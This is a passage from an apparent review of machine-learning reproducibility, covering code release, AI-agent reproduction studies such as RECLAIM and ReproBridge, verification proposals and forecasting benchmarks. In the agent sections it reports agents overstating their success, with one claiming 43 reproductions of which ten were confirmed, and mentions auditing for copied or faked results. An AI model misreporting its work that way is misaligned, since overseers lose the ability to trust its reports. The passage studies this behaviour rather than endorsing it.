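|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Adding the first two outcomes gives the headline figures of six of seven (86%) with code and five of 15 (33%) without. The groups are small, and by Fisher's exact test a gap this large would appear by chance about 6% of the time if code made no difference. The gap in complete agreement, five of seven against one of 15, would appear only about 0.4% of the time.

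But "complete" agreement covers only the experiments that the team finished. In five of the seven studies with code, the team finished at most half of the experiments, and one success rests on a single experiment out of ten. The team finished every experiment in only three of the 22 studies, all without code. The recorded time averages about 25 hours per study with code and 35 without, which understates the difference because the time cap cut off most of the attempts without code.

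The two groups also differ in more than their code. Researchers who release their code may be more careful, or may work on problems that are easier to package. One of the seven was the paper on XGBoost, a widely used software package as well as a method. Where code was available, the team also counted only the experiments that the code covered. Gundersen and colleagues cite three efforts by other researchers to run public code, which had lower success rates of 25%, 26% and 32%. The 25% rate came from only eight papers on language processing.

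Gundersen and colleagues found that poor descriptions of the data hindered reproduction, while the quality of the code's documentation mattered little. Reproduction failed for all four studies that did not explain how they split the data. A statistical model separated successes from failures with 91% accuracy, but it used up to 20 problem types as predictors for only 22 studies and was not tested on others. The finding about splits is plausible on other grounds, and the model adds little to it.

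Raff's finding that papers with public code were hardly easier to reproduce is compatible with the result of Gundersen and colleagues, because Raff never used the code. He tested whether researchers who release code also write clearer papers, and apparently they mostly don't. Gundersen and colleagues tested what happens when the reproducer runs the code. Together, the two studies suggest that running the code helps, but that releasing it is not a sign of a better description.

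### What AI agents managed in 2026

AI agents can now do much of this work, making it possible to test many more papers than one team could. Two large tests in 2026 had very different success rates.

#### RECLAIM: whatever the authors released

Salunkhe and colleagues built RECLAIM from 100 papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. For each paper, they chose one result in advance, usually from the experiment needing the least compute to support the central claim. For one paper, this was an accuracy of 79.42% on a set of satellite images. The agent received the paper, links to any materials released with it and a GPU time budget, but not the detailed configuration of the experiment. It had to install the software, run the experiment and reproduce the result within a set tolerance.

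Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, then graded the logs and output files, ignoring the agent's own account of its success. Human graders scored the same runs without seeing the model's grades and mostly agreed with them (F1 of 0.82).

The table groups the results by what the authors had released and shows how common each situation was among 687 conference papers the team classified. The remaining tenth of these papers were theoretical or depended on materials that nobody could get.

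| Released | Share of classified papers | Papers tested | Reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 33% | 34 | 14 (41%) |
| Code and data, no weights | 44% | 33 | 9 (27%) |
| Data only | 13% | 33 | 5 (15%) |

The best agent was DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the first two rows and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 in the third. The other two agents were Qwen3.6-27B and MiniMax-M2.7. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, so the table does not show what the strongest models can do. Each agent tried each paper only once. DeepSeek's drop from 41% with everything released to 12% with no code is too large to plausibly be chance, but its drop from 41% to 27% could be.

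The agents rarely ran out of computing time. Failed attempts used 29% of their budget on average, and many stopped for avoidable reasons. In 63 of the 400 attempts, the agent wrote the method itself but never checked any part of it against the paper's figures. The agents also misjudged their own work. MiniMax claimed 43 reproductions, of which the grader confirmed ten, while DeepSeek claimed 19 and the grader found 27.

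In another 76 attempts, the agent ran the right experiment but got a number outside the tolerance. RECLAIM did not reproduce the papers by hand, so these mismatches could come from errors by the agent, ordinary variation between runs, or errors in the papers.

An attempt cost $12.21 on average, of which 78% was computing. Because most attempts failed, the cost per confirmed reproduction was $66. A human who spends a working week reproducing a paper costs far more. However, the $66 figure applies only to papers that were reproduced, and the experiment did not reproduce the others at any level of spending.

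#### ReproBridge: results that people had already matched

Of the 742 papers that ICML, another leading conference, highlighted in 2026, Wang and colleagues found 241 with code and some experimental content. They drew 50 of these at random and dropped 14 because of missing materials, heavy computing needs or reliance on closed models. The remaining 36 papers contained 1,463 results to reproduce. Five people ran the experiments on separate machines with help from AI coding tools, and their measurements agreed with 70.3% of the published results.

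| Outcome for the human reproducers | Share of 1,463 results |
|---|---|
| Agreed with the published figure | 70.3% |
| Ran, but gave a different figure | 12.5% |
| Stopped by missing material, software or faulty code | 12.7% |
| Needed too much computing or restricted access | 4.4% |

A major conference had singled out these papers, and they came with official code, but people with ample time still failed to match three in ten of the results.

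Wang and colleagues then gave agents only the 1,029 results that the people had matched. Some agents got the released code unchanged. Others got a package that another agent, Claude Opus 5, had prepared by working through the paper once and recording what it learned. The package contains repaired code, installation instructions, scripts that launch each experiment, and a guide to the settings. A separate auditing program rejected results that an agent had copied or faked.

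| Agent | Original code | Tidied package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 91.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.5% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.2% | 94.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.6% | 90.8% |
| Average | 76.4% | 92.6% |

The tidied package helps weaker models most, presumably because they are worse at filling the gaps that authors leave. When Wang and colleagues removed one part of the package at a time on a subset of 12 papers, success fell from 93.0% to between 87.8% and 89.9%. Success was 81.2% with an earlier agent's untidied working files and 73.9% with the original code. So keeping the scripts from a successful run helps, and explaining them helps more.

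Preparing a package cost about $140 in model fees per paper, and agents that used it spent 17% to 24% less on their own fees. Wang and colleagues calculate that the savings would repay the preparation after 8 to 13 rounds in which a Claude model reproduces all 36 papers. The same calculation gives about 76 rounds for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is much cheaper to run. On fees alone, preparing a package is worthwhile only for papers that many people will reproduce. The stronger reason to prepare one is that more attempts succeed. However, 136 of the 4,116 paired attempts succeeded with the original code and failed with the package.

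#### Why the two sets of rates differ

RECLAIM's best rate is 41% and ReproBridge's average is 76.4%, before any tidying. Selection explains part of the gap, because ReproBridge excluded every result that the human reproducers could not match, while RECLAIM kept papers without knowing whether anyone could reproduce them. If ReproBridge's agents had also attempted the excluded results and failed on all of them, their average would have been about 54%.

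Code is another reason. Every ReproBridge paper came with an official implementation, so the fair comparison is with RECLAIM's 41% for papers with everything released, not its 15% for papers without code. The models also differ. RECLAIM's agents were cheaper models, three of them with open weights, and even within ReproBridge the best and worst agents were 21.6 points apart on the original code. ReproBridge agents had eight H100 processors for up to 24 hours per paper. RECLAIM's processors were in machines with a less common type of chip, and several runs failed because some software packages do not exist for it.

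RECLAIM also scores only one result per paper, while ReproBridge scores an average of 29. Papers with many results therefore weigh more in ReproBridge's rates, although giving every paper equal weight lowered them by only one or two points. RECLAIM's figure is closer to what a reader would face with a paper picked at random. ReproBridge's is closer to how well good agents do with a result known to be reproducible, so neither is a general rate at which agents reproduce machine-learning research.

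#### More than 2,000 conference papers in 19 days

From 15 July to 2 August 2026, Hugging Face and the paper-discussion site AlphaXiv ran a public challenge to reproduce the papers of ICML 2026. Participants chose a paper, used their own coding agents to try to reproduce it, and published a log of the experiments. An automated judge checked the logs, and the organisers reviewed the winning entries themselves (Hugging Face, *ICML 2026 Agent Repro*, 2026).

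In *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, Abid reports that 1,221 people produced 6,816 logs on 2,226 papers. A judge found at least one confirmed claim in 51% of the papers and a full reproduction of 266, or 12%. In 23% of the papers, it found at least one claim that an attempt had contradicted or disputed. The confirmed problems included code that trained on a different loss function from the one in the paper's theory, and padding tokens that distorted a test's scores.

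The organisers found that some of the supposed refutations were wrong. Independent teams also reached conflicting results on 242 papers. Results for many of the remaining papers were inconclusive because materials were missing or participants had run the experiment at a reduced scale. The 12% therefore doesn't estimate how many ICML papers are sound. The challenge shows that volunteers with agents can examine more than 2,000 papers in under three weeks, and that people still have to settle the disagreements.

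Agents are improving at the hardest version of the task, implementing a method from the paper alone. *Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) reports that Paper2Code, a system in which several language models turn a paper into a program, earned a replication score of roughly 45% on a test of 20 ICML papers. That test gives partial credit for the steps an agent completes, so its scores are not comparable with RECLAIM's. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Hughes, 2026), a relatively small model trained specifically to replicate papers did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on papers it had not seen. If this continues, $a$ in the rerun formula will keep falling, but the cost of training each baseline under each new protocol will not.

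### How much code do researchers release?

Estimates of how many papers release code depend on how one counts. Paper2Code found GitHub links in the abstracts of 19.5% of papers at three 2024 conferences. Hicsonmez and colleagues found public repositories for 40% to 50% of papers at five conferences from 2021 to 2025, depending on the conference. Salunkhe and colleagues, who also read the full text and supplements, classified 77% of NeurIPS 2025 papers as having code. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, found code for 87 of 100 experimental papers from the same conference.

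Of the 100 papers, 87 had some code, but Iversen and colleagues' auditing program could locate the code behind every result it traced for only eight papers. The program reported 609 discrepancies in those 87 papers, mostly missing pieces and mismatches between the paper's description and what the code does. Eleven researchers checked 120 of its findings and judged 10% of them wrong or trivial, so the broad picture is probably right.

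The share of papers with code fell in 2025 at all five conferences that Hicsonmez and colleagues studied, after several years of growth. They also found that papers with code have, on average, more than twice as many citations as papers without it, though they note this is only a correlation. Better-known groups may release more code.

Most conferences encourage authors to share code but do not require it. NeurIPS, ICLR and the two main computer-vision conferences tell reviewers that reading the code is optional. Some venues also have authors fill in a checklist stating whether they have reported settings, data and computing needs. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* rejects submissions with an incomplete checklist without review, but does not require code. The database conference VLDB requires it. Gundersen and colleagues want authors to share code and data by default and justify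 any exception, and want editors to be free to reject papers whose justification is poor.

### The argument against requiring code

Raff and Farris call open code valuable but oppose conferences requiring it. They distinguish re-running the authors' code from obtaining the same finding independently, and hold that a result others can only re-run is "at best, ineffective science". They argue that if reviewers take the presence of code as proof of reproducibility, authors have less reason to explain their method properly, because the details are "in the code". Reviewers can then confirm that a program runs without noticing that it does something other than what the paper describes.

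One view is that withholding code is useful because other researchers must then rebuild the method from its description. Methods they cannot rebuild would drop out of use, and authors who want readers would have to write more clearly.

Raff and Farris's main example is word2vec, an influential 2013 method for representing words as lists of numbers. Almost everyone used the original released code or a direct translation of it. Raff and Farris state that six years passed before anyone publicly documented that the code performs different steps from those in the paper. They argue that without released code, failed attempts to rebuild the method would have exposed the mismatch much sooner. They make a related point about Adam, a standard procedure for training neural networks. Many people have re-implemented it successfully, but neither its paper nor its code explains where the default settings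 come from, and researchers in different areas adjusted them inconsistently.

Later evidence supports one of their premises, that papers often don't match their code. Besides Iversen and colleagues' 609 discrepancies, Wang and colleagues found contradictions between paper and code that affected 669 of their 1,463 results. In one case, the learning rate in the paper is a tenth of the one in the code.

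Raff and Farris's conclusion is much weaker than their premise. Somebody could find the mismatch between the word2vec paper and its code only because the code had been released. Without it, many researchers might have assumed the mistake was their own, or given up. Raff's experience also suggests that authors don't always clarify when readers have difficulty, since 24 of the 50 he wrote to never replied. Raff and Farris admit that they have no experiment to test whether withholding code helps, and aren't sure how to design one.

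Withholding code also shifts work onto everyone else. In the invented example, it raises the total for 50 papers from 6,000 hours to 16,000, and groups with less time and money would be affected most. A rebuilt method may also give wrong results. Raff and Farris cite studies from the 1990s in which several teams programmed the same calculation, gave it identical inputs and obtained answers that agreed to only one significant figure.

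Wolter and Veeramacheneni (2025), in *Position*, take the opposite view and ask for better code, written to professional software standards. The ReproBridge experiment partly supports this, since agents did better with repaired code and clear instructions. But a written guide also improved their success even when the code already worked. Conferences can ask authors for both good code and a clear description, and checking both would address much of Raff and Farris's worry about carelessly written papers.

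### Checks that cost less than a rerun

Hicsonmez and colleagues accept that conferences will not require code soon and propose two smaller checks. First, authors would submit the logs their software already records during training, so a reviewer can see whether the paper's numbers come from real runs. Second, they would submit the model's raw outputs and the program that computes the metric, and a reviewer would run the program. Five experienced reviewers who tried this took about five minutes with a short program and between 45 minutes and an hour with a longer one. The conference would publish the verdict and the material alongside the paper.

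For an hour's work or less, the second check could expose many of the scoring problems described earlier, such as dropped test windows.

Hicsonmez and colleagues concede that authors could forge the files, but argue that fraud would at least become more explicit. Honest mistakes could also pass, because a model trained on leaked test data still produces genuine logs, as does an untuned baseline. Private data and hidden test sets would need exemptions.

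López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca (2026), in *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible*, propose checking papers after publication instead. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a scholarly society for computing, already awards badges to papers whose results others have obtained with the authors' materials ("Results Reproduced") or without them ("Results Replicated"). Usually the authors apply, and a committee checks their materials before publication. Under the proposal, any researcher could choose a published paper, reproduce it and send the journal a report. Reviewers would judge the report, and the paper would carry a badge linking to the report. Failed reproductions would also appear with the paper, after the authors had a chance to reply.

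This would give credit for work that currently earns little. The existing outlet, the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026), is now an official part of NeurIPS but accepted only 16 papers this year. López-Moreno and colleagues also argue that readers of an article seldom find a separate reproduction paper, and that a link on the article would solve this.

A badge would be hard to earn, however, because López-Moreno and colleagues would accept only complete verifications. Gundersen and colleagues completed all the experiments in three of 22 studies, and most of what they learned came from partial results, which would earn no badge. Volunteers may also prefer famous papers, so the proposal allows each paper at most one badge of each kind. López-Moreno and colleagues answer the objection that editors have no time by arguing that reading a report takes far less work than running the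 experiments. They suggest a trial with five to ten papers over six months.

Neither proposal would spare anyone the reruns in the formula, since two papers can pass every check and still use different protocols.

López-Moreno and colleagues answer the objection that agents will soon do all of this by arguing that people can be held accountable for a report and that agents are still unreliable. RECLAIM's agents misjudged their own results, and people had to throw out false refutations in the ICML challenge. But the best agents in ReproBridge reproduced about nine in ten of the results that people had matched, at a price that most journals could afford. It would be sensible for agents to attempt every paper and for people to examine the failures, since a failure may mean a bad paper, a bad agent or a missing file.

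## What do shared benchmark repositories standardise, and do they make results comparable?

Checking papers individually cannot make their protocols match, so many fields have tried to agree on a protocol in advance and keep it in a shared repository. How well this works depends on how much of the protocol the repository standardises.

### A complete protocol record

A *protocol record* lists every choice except the method, in enough detail that two people working independently would compute the same score from the same forecasts. The table gives an invented record for forecasting the Portuguese electricity data one day ahead.

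| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data version | *ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014* from the UCI repository, with a checksum (a short code that changes if the file does) |
| Filters | The 321 clients on a published list, 2012 to 2014 only |
| Units and gaps | Average each hour's four kilowatt readings to get kilowatt-hours; fill the skipped hour in March with the mean of its neighbours; halve the doubled hour in October |
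| Split, by row | Training 0–18,411, validation 18,412–21,043, test 21,044–26,303; row 0 is the hour from midnight on 1 January 2012 |
| Scaling | Mean and standard deviation of each client, from the training rows |
| Horizon | 24 hours, with a forecast starting at every test hour that leaves room for one (5,237 forecasts) |
| Look-back rule | Each method chooses 96, 168, 336 or 720 hours by validation error; the first test inputs come from before the test period |
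| Metric code | Mean absolute error in kilowatt-hours over all forecasts, hours and clients, from a published script with a version number |
| Tuning budget | 40 random trials per method within published ranges, judged on validation error |
| Refitting | None |
| Seeds | 0 to 4; report the mean and standard deviation |
| Outputs | Every forecast from every run |

The exact row numbers matter because 70% of 26,304 hours is 18,412.8, so two teams that both report a "70/10/20 split" may round differently. The number of forecasts is a useful check, since a team that counts 5,216 instead of 5,237 has lost the last incomplete batch of 32. Storing the outputs takes little space, as each run produces about 40 million numbers, or roughly 160 megabytes.

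### What each kind of resource fixes

Most shared resources cover only part of such a record. The table shows what the main kinds usually fix, with examples mostly from forecasting.

| Kind | Example | Data | Split and horizon | Scoring code | Tuning effort | Hidden test answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data archive | UCI, Monash | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely | No | No |
| Fixed-split suite | M4, since its contest ended | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
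| Evaluation library | fev | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Library with models included | TSLib, BasicTS+, TFB, BITS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Competition | M4, during its contest | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Live leaderboard | GIFT-Eval, fev-bench | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Collection of published results | Papers with Code | By name | No | No | No | No |

#### Archives

An archive can at least ensure that everyone starts from the same file. Longjohn and colleagues recommend that archives give each dataset a permanent identifier, a new version number whenever its files change, and a named person who answers questions. Without these, errors can persist for decades. The UCI repository has hosted a set of German credit records since 1994 with documentation that mislabels the values of eight variables, including whether a borrower owns or rents a home. In 2019 a researcher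 traced the original papers and donated a corrected version under a new name, but the old version was already widely used in machine-learning research.

The Monash archive collects forecasting data from many fields. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) describes it as datasets without evaluation code, while Qiu and colleagues say it has a pipeline that works only for statistical methods. On either account, a team with a neural forecaster has to write its own evaluation code, and may choose its own forecast horizon or way of averaging.

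#### Competitions

In a competition, the organisers withhold the test answers and score every entry themselves. Spyros Makridakis and colleagues have run the best-known forecasting contests, the M competitions, since 1982. M4, in 2018, had 100,000 series and fixed horizons, from six steps for yearly data to 48 for hourly data, and entrants could not tune on the test answers.

Contest results, though, reflect each team's effort as well as its method. The protection of hidden answers also ends with the contest. Once the organisers of M4 had released the answers, it became a fixed-split suite that later researchers could test on as often as they liked. Qiu and colleagues point out that M3 and M4 came without a pipeline for adding new methods, so later users had to write their own.

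#### Libraries and leaderboards

An evaluation library supplies the program that splits the data and computes the score. The library behind fev-bench, called fev, contains no forecasting models. Shchur and colleagues left them out because bundled models go out of date and require particular versions of other software. Software versions can affect scores. For example, they note that a change in pandas, a common data-handling library, can alter the season length that a program infers from the dates, and therefore any error scaled by last season's values. Each fev result includes the full specification of its task, which is close to the protocol record above but omits tuning and seeds.

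A live leaderboard adds a public ranking that anyone can try to enter. GIFT-Eval, for instance, ranks forecasting models on 97 tasks, according to Shchur and colleagues.

#### Collections of published results

Papers with Code sorted its leaderboards by task, dataset and metric. Those three labels leave out most of what determines a score, such as the split, preprocessing, input length and tuning, so two neighbouring rows could come from different tests. Such a collection helps readers find results but can't make them comparable. A newer collection, *Every Eval Ever*, has fields for many of the missing settings, but these are blank in most of the records it has gathered.

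### Three forecasting benchmarks, three sets of rules

Libraries that include models, such as TSLib, BasicTS+ and TFB, standardise the most, so they should do the most to make results comparable. *Exploring Progress in Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced BasicTS+ because published results for the same model disagreed. The table shows the rules each library's developers used in their own comparisons of long-term forecasters.

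| | TSLib | BasicTS+ | TFB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizons | 96, 192, 336, 720 (influenza: 24, 36, 48, 60) | 336 only | 96, 192, 336, 720; for seven short datasets 24, 36, 48, 60 |
| Look-back | 96, or the best of 96, 192, 336 and 512 | Best of 96, 192, 336 and 720 | 96, 336 and 512; for the short datasets 36 and 104 |
| Tuning | Search over number of layers and model size; the same learning rate and batch size for every model | Published model design; search over training settings such as the learning rate until the result at least matches the original paper | Published settings plus a search, with at most eight sets |
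| Error scale | Standardised | Original units | Standardised |

All of these rules are defensible, but they lead to different conclusions. On the *Time Series Library (TSLib)* leaderboard, changing only the rule for history length changes the ranking. With 96 steps of history, the top three models are TimeXer, iTransformer and TimeMixer, in that order. When the history length is tuned, they are TimeMixer, PatchTST and DLinear.

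Shao and colleagues conclude that the best type of model depends on the data. On road-traffic readings with a steady daily rhythm, the best linear model's average error was 35% to 39% higher than that of the best of three Transformers. On two of the ETT sets, whose average level drifts, the linear models were 4% to 8% better. They argue that the earlier case against Transformers rested on datasets without stable patterns. Qiu and colleagues also find no overall winner, but in their tests Transformers generally do better where the trend is weak and linear models do moderately better where it is strong.

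#### The same models on the same data

BasicTS+ and TFB share seven models and seven datasets at a horizon of 336 steps, so their published tables can be compared directly. The next table covers PEMS08, a dataset of traffic readings taken every five minutes. It divides each model's mean absolute error by DLinear's, because the two libraries report errors on different scales. Lower values are better.

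| PEMS08, 336 steps | BasicTS+ | TFB |
|---|---|---|
| Triformer | **0.55** | 1.01 |
| PatchTST | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Crossformer | 0.64 | **0.76** |
| FEDformer | 0.74 | 2.37 |
| Informer | 0.79 | 1.07 |
| NLinear | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| DLinear | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In BasicTS+, all five Transformers clearly beat the two linear models. In TFB, only two do, and FEDformer's error is more than twice DLinear's. Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.05, about what two unrelated rankings would give, and it is also 0.05 on PEMS04, another traffic dataset. On the other five datasets it is between 0.38 and 0.71. The same model comes first in both libraries only on Weather, although the winning margins on the other four non-traffic datasets are 3% or less.

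The tables don't show which rule causes the reversal on traffic data. BasicTS+ gives its models the time of day and the day of the week as extra inputs, allows a longer look-back window, and measures errors in original units, which gives busy roads more weight. TFB may also have ended up with poor settings for FEDformer, because the model's error on PEMS08 is higher at 336 steps (0.859) than at 720 (0.706).

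Christian Jensen of Aalborg University co-wrote the papers on BasicTS+, TFB and BITS, so the benchmarks' different rules can't be due to ignorance of one another's work. BITS, the 2026 benchmark for series with uneven gaps between readings, rescales data to lie between fixed limits by default. BasicTS+ instead subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which Shao and colleagues say generally gives better results. BITS also sets input and forecast lengths separately for each dataset. On PhysioNet's hospital records, for example, a model takes 24 steps as input and predicts 1, 6 or 12. Eight of the eleven datasets have enough readings for a chronological split, and the other three are split randomly by patient, weather station or other sample.

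BITS reasonably departs from the usual four horizons, since 720 steps means little for a hospital stay. Yan and colleagues also score whether a forecast rises and falls at the right times, because a nearly flat forecast can have a low squared error and still miss every change. These scores sometimes rank the models differently. A single standard for all of forecasting would either leave out such improvements or include them and make its old results obsolete.

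Competing standards still save work. Three libraries that each run the same eight baselines need 24 runs per dataset, whereas 50 papers that each run them under a different protocol need 400. Competing standards also limit the differences in protocol to a few documented sets of rules. But researchers can choose the standard on which their model does best, just as they can choose datasets, and then claim to be best "on a standard benchmark". Reporting results under two standards would help guard against this with little extra work.

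### How fev-bench reports a comparison

The fev-bench collection has 100 tasks from 96 datasets, in fields such as energy, retail and health. It mainly tests *pretrained* forecasters, which learn from a large collection of series and then forecast new ones without further training. In 46 tasks, the model may use *covariates*, additional information such as prices or promotions. Shchur and colleagues gave nearly every dataset a single horizon suited to its use, such as 168 steps for hourly energy demand and 30 for daily shop sales, because repeating one dataset at four horizons adds little new information. They score forecasts over up to 20 successive periods for the smallest datasets and one for the largest.

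#### Win rates and skill scores

The *win rate* of a model is how often it beats its rivals, averaged over all rivals and all tasks:

$$W_j=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{k\neq j}\left(\mathbb{1}[E_{rj}<E_{rk}]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}[E_{rj}=E_{rk}]\right)$$

Here $R$ is the number of tasks, $M$ the number of models, and $E_{rj}$ the error of model $j$ on task $r$. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as half a win.

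The *skill score* measures how much a model reduces the error of a fixed baseline $\beta$, which repeats the value from the same point in the previous season:

$$S_j = 1-\left(\prod_{r=1}^{R}\frac{E_{rj}}{E_{r\beta}}\right)^{1/R}$$

This is one minus the geometric mean of the error ratios. With a geometric mean, halving the error on one task and doubling it on another cancel out, and the choice of baseline does not affect the ranking. fev-bench limits every ratio to between 0.01 and 100 to stop one extreme result from dominating.

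The two measures can disagree, for example when Ash has 90% of the baseline's error on all four tasks of a small benchmark, and Beech has 95% on three and 30% on the fourth.

| Invented example | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Wins against the other | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | **75%** | 10% |
| Beech | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 25% | **29%** |

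Ash is more likely to win on a task picked at random, but Beech removes more error on average because of one large gain. The two measures also rank methods differently in the real results for *probabilistic* forecasts, which give a range of likely values. An ensemble of classical statistical methods wins more often than CatBoost, a tree-based method (45.5% against 34.4%), but has a lower skill score (20.7% against 23.0%).

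Win rates are mathematically equivalent to average ranks, so a model's win rate can also change when someone adds another model to the comparison, as happened to iTransformer when iPatch was added. The skill score depends only on the model and the baseline.

#### Is the difference more than chance?

To judge whether a lead is reliable, Shchur and colleagues resample the 100 tasks with replacement 1,000 times, recompute the scores each time, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If one model's win rate against another stays above 50% across that range, its lead does not depend on a few tasks.

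In the probabilistic results, Chronos-2 comes first with a win rate of 91.4% and a skill score of 47.3%, and its lead over every other model is statistically significant. TiRex (83.3% and 42.6%) and TimesFM-2.5 (79.6% and 42.2%) are too close to rank against each other. These comparisons account for how results might vary with a different selection of tasks, but not for other sources of variation, such as retraining a model from another seed.

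Amazon developed both Chronos-2 and fev-bench, and several people worked on both. The benchmark's emphasis on covariates suits Chronos-2, one of two pretrained models in the comparison that use them. On the 42 tasks whose covariates change over time, its skill score is 47.0% with the covariates and 40.9% without. The emphasis is still reasonable because shops know their own promotions, and the code and tasks are public, so rivals can check them. A benchmark run by an organisation that builds no models would be easier to trust.

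#### Models that have seen the test data

All fev-bench data are public, so a model's pretraining data may include them. Developers must declare, for each task, whether their training data included any part of that dataset at the same frequency. This relies on developers' honesty, but Shchur and colleagues see no practical alternative for a public benchmark. The rule also has a gap, because training on the hourly version of a series does not count as leakage for a test on the daily version.

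When a task is declared to overlap with a model's training data, fev-bench replaces the model's result with that of Chronos-Bolt, an older Amazon model with no declared overlap. Dropping the task for that model alone would mean scoring models on different tasks, and dropping it for everyone would shrink the benchmark as more models declared overlaps. Replacement avoids both problems, but it pulls the model's score towards Chronos-Bolt's, so declaring an overlap lowers the score of a model that did better than Chronos-Bolt on the task and raises the score of one that did worse.

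Overlap was declared for Moirai-2.0 on 28% of the tasks, so its results on those tasks are Chronos-Bolt's. The two models have almost the same win rate, 67.4% and 67.0%. The rule matters little for the other models, whose ranking did not change when Shchur and colleagues left out Moirai-2.0 and dropped the ten tasks on which overlap was declared for any other model.

Hidden test data would close the gap, and so would collecting forecasts before the events happen. Shchur and colleagues regard both as complements to a public benchmark. Researchers can't see where their model fails on hidden data, and waiting for the events can take months.

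### Why weather forecasters share a test

Global weather forecasting has come much closer to a single test. WeatherBench 2 (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023) provides public training data, open evaluation code, stored forecasts from leading models and a website of scores. It covers forecasts up to about two weeks ahead, and its main comparison uses data from 2020, which entrants must not train on.

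Before scoring, the program converts every forecast to the same grid, with points 1.5 degrees apart. For each of a short list of headline quantities, such as the temperature two metres above the ground, it computes

$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{T I J}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\sum_{j=1}^{J} w_i\,(f_{tij}-o_{tij})^2}$$

Here $f$ is the forecast and $o$ the best estimate of what happened, at start time $t$, latitude $i$ and longitude $j$. The weight $w_i$ corrects for differences in cell area. A cell at 60 degrees north covers half the area of one at the equator, so it counts half as much.

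Agreement was easier in weather forecasting than in general forecasting for several reasons. Weather services had compared their forecasts for decades under World Meteorological Organization verification standards, and WeatherBench 2 based its metrics on their practice. There was also a shared public record of past weather, ERA5, which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) builds by combining observations with a physical model. ECMWF's own operational forecast was a strong baseline that nobody could reasonably leave out. Everyone was also forecasting the same atmosphere, whereas a general forecasting benchmark covers unrelated subjects, such as influenza and electricity, that have to be weighted against each other.

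WeatherBench 2 also requires less than TFB or BasicTS+. It scores finished forecasts regardless of how they were produced, so a physical model run on a supercomputer and a neural network can appear in one table. Because it doesn't equalise training data, computing or tuning, it can show which forecasts were more accurate in 2020, but not whether one network design is better than another, which is what most forecasting papers claim.

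Some differences remain even here. The program scores ECMWF's operational forecast against the centre's own estimate of the weather and most neural models against ERA5, because a forecast scored against another system's estimate would start with an error at hour zero. Many neural models also start from ERA5, which includes observations made some hours after the forecast begins. A working weather service would not have those observations yet.

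### Who keeps a repository running?

WeatherBench 2 relies on large institutions for its data and upkeep. Many other resources depend on one company or a few volunteers and could close, as Papers with Code did.

Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor started Papers with Code in 2018 as a free site linking papers to their code, datasets and results, and Facebook, now Meta, bought it in December 2019, according to Coursera. Meta closed it on 24 July 2025, though Codesota's *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025* gives the date as 24 or 25 July. Users said they had no warning, and some found on 26 July that the address led to GitHub. The live leaderboards and their API disappeared, but an archive of the data remains. Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the address led to a page of trending papers at Hugging Face. Codesota presents itself as a successor, so it has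 an interest in stressing the loss, but its account of the closure agrees with Coursera's.

The day after Papers With Code closed, Julien Chaumond of Hugging Face announced a partnership with Meta to build a successor, but its list of popular papers did not replace the old site's tables of results. Niels, a member of Hugging Face's open-source team, later wrote on the forum Hacker News that he was reviving the site, starting with well-known models. He said AI agents read the papers and built the leaderboards, and he checked the results. Blockchain.News' *Hugging Face revives Papers With Code datasets* (2026) reports that Hugging Face acquired the domain and the datasets in June 2026, but it relies on a single social-media post.

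Agents should make such a collection much easier to maintain. They don't solve its older problem, because a score that an agent copies correctly from a paper was still produced under that paper's protocol. The revival, as Niels described it, also depended on one person's checking.

When a repository closes, its warnings about datasets can also disappear. Longjohn and colleagues cite Papers with Code as an example of good practice because its page for Tiny Images, a set of 80 million small pictures, carried a notice that the creators had withdrawn the data over offensive content. That page went offline with the rest of the site.

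A resource can also fall behind without closing. TSLib's developers and volunteers were still adding features in December 2025, but the leaderboard on its front page was dated March 2024. Benchmarks that include models need the most maintenance, because every model must keep working as the software around it changes. Shchur and colleagues kept models out of fev partly for this reason.

Hugging Face hosts the live leaderboards of fev-bench and of TIME, another recent forecasting benchmark, and fev loads its data through Hugging Face's software. This makes the resources easy to find, but a change of policy at one company could affect all of them. Storing a dated copy of the data, code and results elsewhere, with a permanent identifier, would take little effort and would let researchers repeat a comparison after the leaderboard has gone.

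### Does a shared benchmark improve a field?

Advocates of shared benchmarks often cite success stories. Qiu and colleagues, for example, credit ImageNet with an instrumental role in the progress of computer vision. The history is consistent with that view, but computing power and the amount of available data grew in the same years, and we can't observe how the field would have progressed without ImageNet.

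The papers on the forecasting benchmarks described here compare models, but they don't measure whether later papers became more consistent or chose better methods. A controlled study of those effects would compare similar fields with and without a common test, or the same field before and after one, while allowing for other changes. Brigato and colleagues call for standardised evaluation because small changes in set-up reorder the models, which is good evidence of the problem but not of how well standardisation works.

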